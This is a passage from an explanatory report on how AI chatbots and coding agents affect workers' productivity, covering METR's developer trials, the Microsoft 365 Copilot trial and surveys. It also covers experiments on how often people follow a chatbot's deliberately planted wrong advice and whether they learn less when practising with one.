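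The real time savings were probably larger, because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial. Between 30% and 50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and one described avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. If the tasks with the greatest savings never enter a trial, the measured average will be too low. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of these. METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse.

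Timing tasks had also become difficult, because a developer can start an agent on one job and do something else while it runs. METR therefore calls its estimates unreliable and treats them as a probable lower bound. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR still reads the data as a sign that recent models speed developers up materially. It bases this partly on interviews with participants, a kind of evidence that its first trial had shown to be unreliable. But the estimate for the returning developers also moved from a clear slowdown to a probable speed-up, which is hard to explain by enthusiasm alone.

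So the slowdown is best treated as a finding about early 2025. The gap between believed and measured speed may have persisted, but its current size is unknown. METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. An 18% cut in time means working about 1.2 times as fast. The two figures come from different people using tools from different dates, so the difference between them doesn't measure the gap.

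There is still reason to think some of these workers exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who, on two or more questions, had claimed at least a tenfold gain in the value of their work. It could see public results from two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain.

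The most recent evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research across the company. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the analysis, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. These results make it implausible that AI still slows down skilled programmers in general, but they don't show how much time any one programmer saves or whether that programmer would estimate it correctly.

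### Faster at what?

Even people who judge their time correctly can overstate how much they gain from a chatbot, because it changes which tasks they take on. METR gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day and spends an hour on each document or piece of code, producing four of each. When AI halves the time a piece of code takes, she uses the time saved to write more code, and produces four documents and eight pieces of code.

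She is 33% more productive measured by her old day's work, which would now take six hours instead of eight, and 50% more productive measured by her new day's work, which would once have taken 12 hours. Both figures are correct, but if she chooses her tasks sensibly, the gain in the value of her work lies between them, because the extra code is useful but not useful enough for her to have written it before.

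The gap widens as the tool gets faster. If a piece of code used to take five hours and now takes one, the corresponding figures in METR's example are 67% and 200%. In the survey, the median gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR asked the question, compared with three times for speed.

Estimates based on AI-assisted tasks alone can be higher still. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 records of seven staff members' work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A language model guessed how long each task would have taken without AI, and the resulting time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. This is partly because people use an agent most where it saves the most time, and they would never have started some of these tasks without it.

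### What checking costs

Whether a chatbot saves time overall depends on how often it is wrong and how many of its mistakes users miss. Suppose Ruth takes 30 minutes to write a letter without a chatbot. One in 50 of her letters contains a serious mistake, such as a wrong deadline, and the company spends 300 minutes on complaints and corrections for each of these. That adds an average of six minutes per letter, for a total of 36 minutes.

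With the chatbot, she spends four minutes typing in the facts and eight minutes checking the draft, or 12 in total. She catches two thirds of the serious mistakes. If 10% of drafts contain one, about 3.3% of her letters go out with a serious mistake, which adds ten minutes per letter when averaged over all her letters. The total is then 22 minutes, and she saves 14. This leaves out the minute or two she needs to correct a mistake.

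The gain disappears when 24% of drafts contain a serious mistake. At that rate, 8% of letters go out wrong, which adds an average of 24 minutes per letter and brings the total back to 36. If she doesn't check the drafts, she spends only four minutes on each letter, but every mistake gets through.

| Drafts with a serious mistake | Minutes saved per letter, with checking | Minutes saved per letter, without checking |
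|---|---|---|
| 2% | 22 | 26 |
| 4% | 20 | 20 |
| 10% | 14 | 2 |
| 24% | 0 | −40 |

When the chatbot's error rate is below 4%, checking its answers takes more time than it saves. A busy person may therefore reasonably stop checking a very accurate chatbot, provided she knows how accurate it is and its mistakes are no more serious than she thinks. If she doesn't check, the chatbot stops being worth using at an error rate of about 11%.

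The result depends on how well Ruth checks the letters and how much time each missed mistake takes to resolve. In Skitka's flight simulation, students followed about 65% of the monitor's wrong instructions. If Ruth missed that share of the chatbot's mistakes, the gain would disappear at an error rate of about 12% instead of 24%. If she checked as carefully as first assumed, but each missed mistake took 3,000 minutes to resolve because some clients sued, the gain would disappear at about 8%. The longer mistakes take to resolve, the less the time saved in drafting matters, and the more the result depends on whether more letters go out wrong than before.

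Ruth might never notice that she had reached the break-even point, because the chatbot looks like a great success to her. At an error rate of 24%, 92 of every 100 letters go out without a serious mistake, and she finishes each of those 18 minutes sooner than she used to. The other eight take up 40 hours in total, but the complaints arrive weeks later and may go to a colleague.

Something similar may happen in software companies, where developers review each other's code. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used data from 718 firms to compare those that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding agents made developers more productive at writing code, but part of the time saved became extra work for reviewers. Reviews took longer, drew more comments and sent a larger share of the code back for revision.

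The reviewers could respond by checking less. Armstrong and Shah (2026), in *Humans in the Loop*, a summary of research at more than fifty companies, warn that workers may be tempted to hand in impressive-looking work that hides errors, and that users need enough expertise to check the AI's output. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, looked for signs that 669 developers became less careful after their projects began using coding agents. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more lenient. But the same happened in projects with no visible agent activity, so Awan attributes the change to wider shifts in the profession. Developers in those projects may have used chatbots privately, which would hide some of the effect. The developers who worked with agents tested their code somewhat more than before, which suggests they had not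 stopped checking.

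## Do gains on single tasks become better performance in a job?

Gains on single tasks only partly carry over to performance in a job. Workers who use a chatbot typically report saving a few per cent of their working hours, and researchers have so far found little sign that this raises output or pay. Trials of single tasks found much larger savings, but most measured only work that a chatbot was likely to help with.

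### From one task to a whole week

If a chatbot cuts the time for certain tasks by 30%, and those tasks fill 10% of a person's working week, it saves 3% of her working time, or 72 minutes in a 40-hour week. Even if it did these tasks instantly, it would save her only 10%.

For a whole company, the number of people who use the chatbot matters too. If only half of the employees with this job use it, the average saving falls to 1.5%. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, apply the same reasoning to a whole economy:

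total gain = Σ ωₜ × aₜ × gₜ

Here ωₜ is task t's share of all work, aₜ is the share of people doing that task who use AI for it, and gₜ is how much more productive AI makes them. The sum runs over all tasks. The formula treats tasks as independent, so it leaves out cases where speeding up one task creates more work in another, as when programmers write more code for their colleagues to review.

To estimate the middle term, Bick and colleagues surveyed American workers four times between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed each person the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did and which they used generative AI for. By May 2026, 45% of workers used it for their job. The researchers call this adoption "widespread but shallow". In more than 80% of occupations, over a fifth of workers used AI, but the highest figure for any single task was 61%, for reading documents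 to gather technical information. These numbers may be somewhat low, because people don't always realise that a program they use has AI built in.

### The Copilot trial in 66 companies

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a large trial of how a workplace assistant affects a whole week's work. It covered 7,137 workers at 66 large companies between September 2023 and October 2024. A randomly chosen half received Microsoft 365 Copilot (a different product from GitHub Copilot), which is built into Microsoft's programs for email, documents and video meetings. The companies were supposed to keep to this assignment for six months, but some workers in the other half got Copilot anyway. Microsoft's software recorded what people did but not what they wrote. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft, though Dillon and colleagues state that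 the company reviewed the paper only for privacy.

Before the trial, the workers spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot reduced this by 1.3 hours, or 11%. Using it in at least half of the weeks reduced email time by 3.6 hours, or 31%.

As with GitHub Copilot, the two figures differ because many people made little use of the tool. Workers who were given it used it in 41% of the weeks on average, and one in ten never opened it. The 1.3 hours comes from comparing everyone who was offered Copilot with everyone who was not. The researchers didn't compare regular users with everyone else because people who take to a new tool may differ from their colleagues in other ways. They then scaled up the 1.3 hours because the offer had turned only some people into regular users. The published figures imply that this was about 36 in every 100 workers, and 1.3 divided by 0.36 gives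 the 3.6 hours.

The scaled figure of 3.6 hours assumes that occasional users saved no time, so it is too high if they saved any. The 1.3-hour figure does not depend on this assumption and is about 3% of a 40-hour week.

It's also not certain that people processed their email faster. The software counted gaps of less than 15 minutes between emails as time spent on email, and workers with Copilot handled their email in fewer sessions. Some of the reduction in email time may come from checking the inbox less often. That could still be a benefit, since regular users gained four hours a week in blocks of at least 30 minutes without email and replied to about as many conversations as before.

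The results for documents were less clear. On average, workers with Copilot did not finish documents significantly sooner, and the total number they finished hardly changed. But regular users finished documents that several people had edited about 73 hours sooner, a quarter of the usual 12 days. These figures count all the time from start to finish, most of which nobody spends writing. Perhaps Copilot made it easier to keep up with colleagues' changes, so drafts sat untouched for less time.

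### Why meetings stayed the same

Workers used Copilot most often in video meetings, where it can summarise the discussion and list what people agreed to do. Yet they spent as much time in meetings as before, about five hours a week.

One possible reason is that two effects cancelled out. Good summaries might make some meetings unnecessary and others more worthwhile. If so, the kinds of meetings people attended should have changed, but Dillon and colleagues found only small changes, such as a 5% rise in the number of recurring meetings.

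They think it more likely that changing meetings requires agreement. Anyone can change how they deal with their own inbox, but one person can't shorten a weekly meeting or decide to replace it with a summary. The typical participant had only one close colleague with Copilot. Workers given Copilot were also slightly more likely to arrive late to meetings or leave early, which fits this account because they could do so without asking anyone.

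If coordination is the obstacle, people with more Copilot users around them should have changed more. Dillon and colleagues found no clear difference, but the test was weak because even in the half of the sample with more such colleagues, an average of only 37% of a worker's close colleagues had the tool. A company that gave everyone Copilot and reorganised its meetings around it might get quite different results, as might one that used 2026 models.

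### Where the saved time goes

Workers surveyed in several countries report time savings of about the size the arithmetic suggests. *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (Merola, Ernst and colleagues, 2026), a review for the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, reports that users save an average of about 3% of working hours in Denmark, 3.8% in South Korea and 5.4% in the United States. Averaged over all workers, including those who don't use AI, the Korean and American figures both fall to 1.4%. These are all workers' own estimates, which can be wrong. The programmers in METR's first trial believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

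The review also finds that gains are uneven and more reliable for simple tasks than for complex ones, as in the trials described earlier. In Korea, about 70% of the time a typical user saved came from a single task.

Whether people produce more depends on what they do with the time they save. Ruth might write more letters, check her letters more carefully, help a colleague, have a coffee or go home early. Only the first would show up in a count of letters. The Korean workers who saved more time were not much more likely to say they produced more. They spent some of the time on other tasks and some on on-the-job leisure, which rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of their time.

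Danish workers reported a different pattern. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), 85% of chatbot users said they put saved time into other tasks, about 30% said they did more of the same task, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks. (People could give more than one answer.) Workers in the two countries may really spend the time differently, but some may also be reluctant to say in a survey that they spend it on breaks.

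Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 people in 11 occupations where chatbots should be especially useful, such as accounting, teaching and software development, and linked the answers to monthly records of pay and hours up to December 2024. Chatbot users earned about 9% more than similar non-users if their employer encouraged chatbots, and 4% more if not. But the gap existed before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and it did not widen afterwards. The researchers can rule out average effects on earnings or recorded hours larger than 2%. They found no effect even among people who used a chatbot daily or who said it saved them more than an hour each day they used it.

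This result is only limited evidence about performance. The study would have detected a 3% saving of time if it had turned fully into higher pay, but not if only half of it had, because a 1.5% rise was too small to detect. Workers may also have become more productive without being paid more, or accepted the same pay for easier work. Two years may be too short for pay to adjust.

Company-level evidence points the same way, however. Merola and colleagues describe a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% of all the firms reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. Some may have missed a small gain, since a company that doesn't measure its employees' output can't detect a 1% rise.

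### New tasks and longer days

Some of the saved time goes into new work that chatbots create. In the Danish survey, about 8% of users had taken on entirely new tasks where the employer did nothing to promote chatbots, and the share was roughly twice as high where the employer promoted them. About 35% of the new AI-related tasks involved checking the output or making sure that its use followed the rules. Another 26% involved fitting chatbots into how the workplace operates, for example by writing a policy on their use.

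Chatbots that save one person time can also create work for others. Among Danish teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% said chatbots had added to their workload, mostly because they had to watch for and respond to students' use of AI.

Employees who used AI at one American technology company seem to have worked faster but also taken on more. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the University of California, Berkeley, followed the company, which had 200 employees, for eight months. According to Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, they found that product managers began writing code and researchers took on engineering tasks. Employees kept several AI conversations running at once, and work spread into lunch breaks, evenings and weekends, though nobody had told them to do this. They hardly noticed that they were working, because writing to a chatbot felt like chatting.

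The researchers describe a cycle in which faster work raises expectations of speed, which leads people to rely on AI more and attempt more. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from one company in an industry that was changing quickly, so hours there might have grown anyway. The Copilot trial, which had a control group, found a small change in the opposite direction. Workers who were given the tool spent 18 minutes less per week on email outside their normal hours, and regular users about 50 minutes less. The trial's measure covered only email, so they may have spent that time on other work. The Danish records show no change in hours, but payroll data would probably miss short periods of unpaid work at home.

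In April 2026, Armstrong and Shah still described the effect of new technologies on job quality as largely unclear. The effect may depend on which part of the work the AI takes over. In a telemarketing study that Merola and colleagues cite, an AI found potential customers and people then tried to persuade them to buy. Skilled agents did better, but less skilled agents could do worse because a larger share of their calls were difficult.

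### Who becomes sought after

Employees may work together more when they have a chatbot, even though it can answer questions they would otherwise ask colleagues. In *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues (2026) studied 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm. They gave a randomly chosen group an assistant that drew on the firm's own knowledge. After three months, these employees worked with more colleagues and exchanged knowledge more often than the control group.

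The researchers suggest that the assistant freed up time for working with others and also made its users more valuable as sources of knowledge. Specialists, who have deep expertise in one field, gained more as sources of knowledge than generalists, whose work draws on several fields. The number of projects people carried out increased more for generalists.

So a tool can change how people work together, even though Copilot did not change meetings. The assistant's access to the firm's own knowledge may explain the difference, but the two trials also measured different things. Being sought after is not always good for an employee. A specialist who answers twice as many questions may be helping the firm while falling behind on her own work, and a count of her projects would not include that help.

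### Who decides, and who answers for mistakes

In the Copilot trial, use varied widely by employer, from an average of 6% of weeks at one company to 75% at another. The employer explained about 26% of the variation in use, compared with 12% for the person's earlier habits with email, meetings and documents. The researchers could not see what the companies did differently, but they suspect that training and management played a part.

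In Denmark, 43% of the surveyed workers had an employer who encouraged chatbot use, and 6% had one who prohibited it. Among workers whose employers offered encouragement, training and a company chatbot, 93% had used a chatbot for work, compared with 41% of those whose employers offered none of these. Ipsos' *The uneven transition* (2026), a later survey of Danish employees, found that half had no clear expectations from their employer about how to use AI.

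Workers with more control over their jobs may also find it easier to adopt AI. Bick and colleagues compared actual use of AI with earlier predictions based on what the technology can do. Use tended to exceed the predictions in occupations where people have a lot of autonomy in how they do their work, but fell short in clerical jobs. Bick and colleagues suggest that autonomous workers face fewer obstacles and have more reason to increase their output, while clerical workers may have weaker technical skills or face rules about privacy and compliance. These explanations for the correlation are guesses, but they fit the Copilot trial, where people changed the things they could change on their own.

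The people who decide whether to adopt AI may also want different things from it than the people who have to work with it. Executives in the survey expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. The top executives used AI for only about an hour and a half a week on average, so few of them can have known from experience how long it takes to check the output.

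Bick and colleagues note that AI use is low in some work involving care or safety, and suggest that responsibility or legal liability may discourage people from using it. For example, a nurse who would take the blame for a wrong dose has a good reason to work it out without a chatbot, if she has the choice.

Ruth may not have that choice. With the chatbot, a letter takes her 12 minutes, eight of which she spends checking the draft. If her manager sets a target of 60 letters in an eight-hour day, she has eight minutes for each letter and can spend only four of them checking. She still signs the letters, so if one gives a client the wrong deadline, the complaint will name her, even though her manager decided how much checking she could do.

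## How often do people follow a chatbot's wrong advice?

In the main experiments on this question, people who consulted a chatbot and got a wrong answer adopted it about three times out of four. The researchers planted the errors, so the experiments do not show how often chatbots mislead people in ordinary life, which also depends on how often chatbots make mistakes.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

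In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three experiments with 1,372 people, who each worked through seven short problems from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. Psychologists use this test to see whether people check their first thought. In its best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

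Some participants could open a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o next to each problem. They could ignore it or chat with it about anything. Hidden instructions controlled only its replies about the problem on the screen. It gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

The first experiment tested 359 people in a university laboratory, about a third of whom had no chatbot. That group solved 45.8% of the problems correctly. People with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% correctly when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. These averages include the nearly half of problems on which people never opened the chatbot. When they did open it, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

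When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they took its answer 79.8% of the time, but many would have given the same tempting answer anyway. The fall in accuracy is a better measure of the chatbot's influence. Accuracy fell by 14.3 points (before rounding) across all problems, and people opened the chatbot on 52.8% of them. If the chatbot made no difference on the problems where people left it closed, accuracy fell by about 27 points on those where they opened it. The rate of over-reliance is therefore about 80% if it means accepting any wrong advice, but about 27% if it means accepting wrong advice when one would have been right alone.

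The chatbot also made people more confident. Those with access rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, and those without it at 65. Some increase was justified, since people with access got slightly more problems right overall (51% against 46%), but their confidence rose by twice as much as their accuracy. Confidence also did not clearly fall among those who happened to receive more wrong answers. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Nave says the sign of cognitive surrender is that when the chatbot is wrong, people do worse than they would without it and are more confident.

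### Time pressure, pay and feedback

In the second experiment, 485 people could use the chatbot for every problem except one, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per problem. On the problem without the chatbot, the timer cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Correct advice from the chatbot more than made up for the lost time. People with the timer who opened the chatbot at least twice got 71.3% of problems right when its advice was correct and 12.1% when it was wrong.

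People followed wrong advice about as often with the timer (72%) as without it (75%). But those who rejected the advice under time pressure usually failed to find the right answer or ran out of time, which Shaw and Nave counted as a wrong answer.

The third experiment tested whether payment and feedback would make people more careful. Of 450 people recruited online, about half earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and were told immediately after each problem whether they had got it right. This group rejected 42% of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20% in the other group. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92% against 88%), so they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

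Shaw and Nave always combined the pay with the feedback, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Outside a laboratory, feedback is harder to provide than pay, because mistakes like Ruth's may be discovered only weeks later. Even with both, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

### Who resisted

About a third of the people in the second experiment opened the chatbot once or never. They trusted AI less than frequent users did and said they enjoyed difficult thinking more, but scored about the same on a short intelligence test.

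Across the three experiments, among people who did ask the chatbot, scoring one standard deviation higher on that test went with 63% lower odds of following a wrong answer instead of correcting it. Enjoying thinking one standard deviation more went with 54% lower odds, while trusting AI one standard deviation more went with odds more than four times as high.

These are correlations. Participants answered the questions about trust after the puzzles, so those who had just accepted several of the chatbot's answers may have reported more trust for that reason. People who score well on intelligence tests also tend to be good at this kind of puzzle, so the result doesn't show that they would catch a chatbot's mistakes about tenancy law.

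### When relying on the chatbot still pays

Whether people gain or lose overall depends on how often the chatbot is right. Call that share p. In the first experiment, access raised accuracy by about 25 points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by about 15 when it was wrong, so the average change is

25p − 15(1 − p)

This is zero when 40p = 15, or p = 0.375, so these users gained on average if the chatbot was right more than 37.5% of the time. The researchers had rigged it to fail on every second problem, so it was right 50% of the time, which is why people with access still did better overall.

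The calculation assumes that people rely on the chatbot in the same way however accurate it is. If greater accuracy only leads them to consult it more often, the gain and the loss grow in proportion and the break-even point doesn't change. But they may also stop checking its answers. If that doubled the loss to 30 points and left the gain at 25, the chatbot would have to be right about 55% of the time for them to break even. Someone who adopts every answer is as accurate as the chatbot, so she benefits only if it is more accurate than she would be alone.

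Skilled people need a more accurate chatbot to benefit from its advice. In the third experiment, pay and feedback made people much better at solving the puzzles on their own, so wrong advice could hurt their results more and right advice could help them less.

| Group | Right without chatbot | Right when chatbot was right | Right when chatbot was wrong | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
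| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

(The first row gives 36% instead of 37.5% because it uses the unrounded effects.) The figures for the third experiment are rough, since each person solved only one problem without the chatbot, but they show that wrong advice still did harm when people were more careful. With wrong advice, the paid group did 18.7 points worse than when working alone, and the unpaid group did 11.7 points worse.

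The formula counts every problem equally, so an average gain can also hide rare, costly errors. Suppose a woman asks 100 questions of a chatbot that is right 98% of the time. By the formula, its good advice gives her 24.5 more right answers and its bad advice 0.3 fewer. If each extra right answer is worth $10, but each extra wrong one costs $1,000 because it concerns a tax deadline or the dose of a drug, she gains $245 and loses $300. She would make the expensive mistake only about once in 330 questions, so she could use the chatbot for months and only benefit from it.

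### Giving up on "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave scored answers only as right or wrong, but outside a test people can often say that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro studied that option in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), which reports five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline to answer any question. Text on the internet seldom mentions such details, so a language model is likely to make them up. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

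In the experiment with the largest effect, people declined to answer 44% of the time without the chatbot and 3% of the time with it. Across the groups without bonuses, the share of right answers fell from 27.5% without the chatbot to 9.2% with it. This share would not have fallen if people had used the chatbot only for questions they couldn't answer, so many must have given a wrong answer in place of a right one that they already had or would have reached.

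The researchers measured confidence in only one experiment, where it averaged 30 out of 100 without the chatbot and 76 with it. Participants rated their confidence after every question, apparently including those they declined to answer, which would lower the average for the group without the chatbot. This can explain little of the difference, because that group declined only 17% of the questions. Even if they rated their confidence at zero on all of those, their average for the questions they answered would be about 36.

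Marcoccia and colleagues also tried paying people 10 cents for each right answer and charging them 10 cents for each wrong one, with no penalty for declining to answer. In the experiment that reminded people of this rule at every question, paid people with the chatbot consulted it less than unpaid people did and were right more often (16% against 11%). But they declined only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for paid people without the chatbot. At these rates, the average person would lose 36 cents over the six questions with the chatbot and 3 cents without it.

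Showing the chatbot's answer automatically had much the same effect as letting people ask for it. Without payments, people declined 1% of the time when the answer appeared automatically, compared with 35% when they saw no answer. Automatic display is closer to how people see AI answers at the top of search results, where they may not have chosen to consult a chatbot.

### Judging the news

A study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) shows how people respond when the chatbot is right. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) showed people headlines with pictures, half of them real and half AI-generated, and asked which were real. Participants then discussed each item with a chatbot instructed to persuade them of the correct verdict. The researchers had tested the chatbot on 55 items beforehand and dropped the six it got wrong.

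The discussions raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. People who started out wrong changed their verdict in 81% of conversations, and those who started out right kept theirs in 99%. So people's readiness to go along with a chatbot can correct their false beliefs, even though it lowers their scores on a rigged puzzle.

The study lasted four weeks, and participants judged new items alone at the beginning and end of each of three sessions. Their accuracy at detecting fake news by themselves fell by 15 points between the test at the end of the first session and the test at the end of the last, both taken just after they had used the chatbot. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* incorrectly reports this as a drop compared with before the study. On the tests at the beginning of each session, accuracy fell by 6.8 points, which could be chance.

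Rani and colleagues suggest that tiredness or short-term dependence on the chatbot explains part of the larger drop. Their study had no comparison group working without a chatbot, and they analysed only 67 of the 105 people they recruited. The evidence that the chatbot helped people during the conversation is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it weakened their judgement. According to MIT News, about a quarter of the participants felt they were getting better at spotting fakes.

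### Planted errors and small stakes

Someone who uses a good chatbot for ordinary questions will get far less wrong advice than the participants in these studies did. No leading chatbot of 2026 gets half of all simple arithmetic puzzles wrong. For the film questions, Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately chose a weak model. When they gave the same questions to three stronger models, those models were often right on all but the hardest.

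It is less clear whether people follow a wrong answer more or less readily when mistakes are rare. People may be less alert then, as pilots are with a monitor that seldom fails. But Shaw and Nave planted wrong answers that people find tempting, and real mistakes may be easier to notice.

People also follow wrong advice in more realistic tasks. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, participants ranked survival equipment, summarised an article and planned a trip with a chatbot that was set up to make plausible errors. Those who adopted the most errors tended to skip the instructions and paste in whole blocks of text. Some of them hesitated, but they checked the claim by asking the same chatbot a follow-up question, and then accepted the error.

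Other experiments find much less over-reliance. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared how members of the American public and cadets at the United States Military Academy used advice from an AI decision aid. It reports that the public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. These percentages seem to count all trials, including those where the advice was right, so they are not comparable with Shaw and Nave's 80%. Both groups rejected right advice more often than they accepted wrong advice, so under-reliance can be the more common mistake.

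The stakes in the chatbot experiments were tiny, and larger ones might make people more careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias varies with the task, the tool's design and how accountable people are for the result. But motivation helps only if people can act on it. They can solve a puzzle by working through it again, but they can't check the colour of a uniform that way if they have never seen the film, so their best choice is to decline to answer. Declining was free and took no skill, yet people with the chatbot rarely did it, even when wrong answers cost them money.

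### Is it unreasonable to trust a usually reliable source?

A participant who opened ChatGPT to solve a simple puzzle had good reason to expect the right answer, but the researchers had secretly set it up to give wrong answers. Shaw and Nave partly accept this objection. They write that surrender is not inherently irrational, and Nave told The Capitol Forum that it makes sense when the AI is right.

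People usually can't know in advance whether a chatbot is right, so the test is how well their trust matches its accuracy. UC Irvine (2025) describes experiments in which Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 Americans to judge a language model's answers to test questions. People generally overestimated how accurate the answers were. Steyvers calls the difference between models' knowledge and people's estimates of it the "calibration gap". This may be partly because chatbots don't show doubt as people do. Danny Oppenheimer, a psychologist who studied chatbots' overconfidence, points out in Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* that a person who is unsure may frown or answer slowly.

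The third puzzle experiment partly tests whether people adjust their trust. Participants who received feedback could discover that the chatbot was unreliable, and they rejected its wrong answers twice as often. But they still accepted most of them, although a few seconds of arithmetic would have exposed many of the errors. Some of those acceptances came early, before participants had learned much from the feedback. Shaw and Nave averaged over all the times people consulted the chatbot, so their figures don't show how far trust had fallen by the end.

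Following the chatbot's wrong advice is easier to defend on the film questions. People who had no idea of the answer didn't reduce their accuracy by repeating the chatbot's, and they had no particular reason to know that this model was bad at visual details. It is harder to defend people who gave up an answer they remembered, or who rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 based on a single reply they hadn't checked.

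### Does "cognitive surrender" add anything to automation bias?

Shaw and Nave start from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). They add AI as System 3, which operates outside the brain and can support or replace the other two. They see automation bias as a matter of specific errors, and cognitive surrender as a state in which a person stops deliberating altogether and takes the AI's judgement as their own.

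Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Think*, object that this is ordinary deference, like accepting a doctor's diagnosis without following the reasoning. They expect a confident human adviser giving the same answers would have produced much the same results. They also find the theory inconsistent, because a person can surrender only to something outside herself, so an AI she surrenders to can't be one of her own systems of thought. They are defending a rival theory, in which AI is a "System 0" that filters and arranges information before a person starts thinking about it.

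Shaw and Nave's experiments can't settle this, because none of them included a human adviser. Shaw and Nave also didn't observe deliberation directly. They counted it as surrender whenever someone accepted a wrong answer, even if the person had thought about it and made a mistake. When the chatbot was right, someone who checked its answer carefully looked the same in the data as someone who copied it.

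Other evidence is mixed. In Sánchez's review, wrong advice misled doctors about equally whether it seemed to come from an AI or a human expert, which supports the critics. But Marcoccia and colleagues note that people usually give other people's advice too little weight, moving only about a third of the way towards it, whereas participants in their own study often abandoned a right answer completely. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues also cite a study in which biased AI systems distorted people's judgements more than biased people did.

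The tendency to defer to advice may not be new, but chatbots give people more chances to do so. Shaw describes AI to Wharton Executive Education (2026) as "an expert across all sorts of different domains" that people can consult whenever they like and that seldom expresses doubt. Few people have that kind of access to a doctor, a lawyer and an accountant.

Which earlier findings apply to chatbots matters more than what the behavior is called. If people accept a chatbot's errors for the same reasons Skitka's students accepted the flight monitor's, telling them to check will probably do little, since that instruction made no measurable difference in her experiment.

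## Do people learn less when a chatbot helps them practise?

People often learn less from practice when a chatbot gives them the answers, even if the answers are right. In trials on fractions, school mathematics and programming, people who had practised with a chatbot later did worse on their own than people who had practised without one. But in another trial, students learned more with a chatbot, and most of those who used it asked it to explain things.

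### Fractions and reading

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 Americans. (This is not the Liu whose team planted errors in a chatbot's advice.) In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems of increasing difficulty. About half had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it the solutions, so people could get one just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

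Those who had used the chatbot solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

The first trial had a serious flaw. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to keep only people who could do basic fractions. But someone with a chatbot could pass this test without being able to do them. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 controls and only six of the 191 people with the chatbot. It therefore removed many of the weakest people from the control group but kept similar people in the chatbot group, which would produce a gap even if the chatbot had no effect. If everyone removed would have failed all three final problems, both full groups would have averaged about 55%. That assumption is extreme, but it shows that the first trial proves little by itself.

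In the second trial, 667 people were given three easy problems before anyone had a chatbot, and the researchers excluded those who got none right, this time 41 from each group. They also gave the control group a sidebar with worked examples and removed it before the final problems, so that both groups lost a form of help. The chatbot group got 71% of the final problems right, against 77% for the control group, or about one fewer right answer for every six people. This gap was smaller than in the first trial but still statistically significant. The overall difference in how often people skipped problems was not significant.

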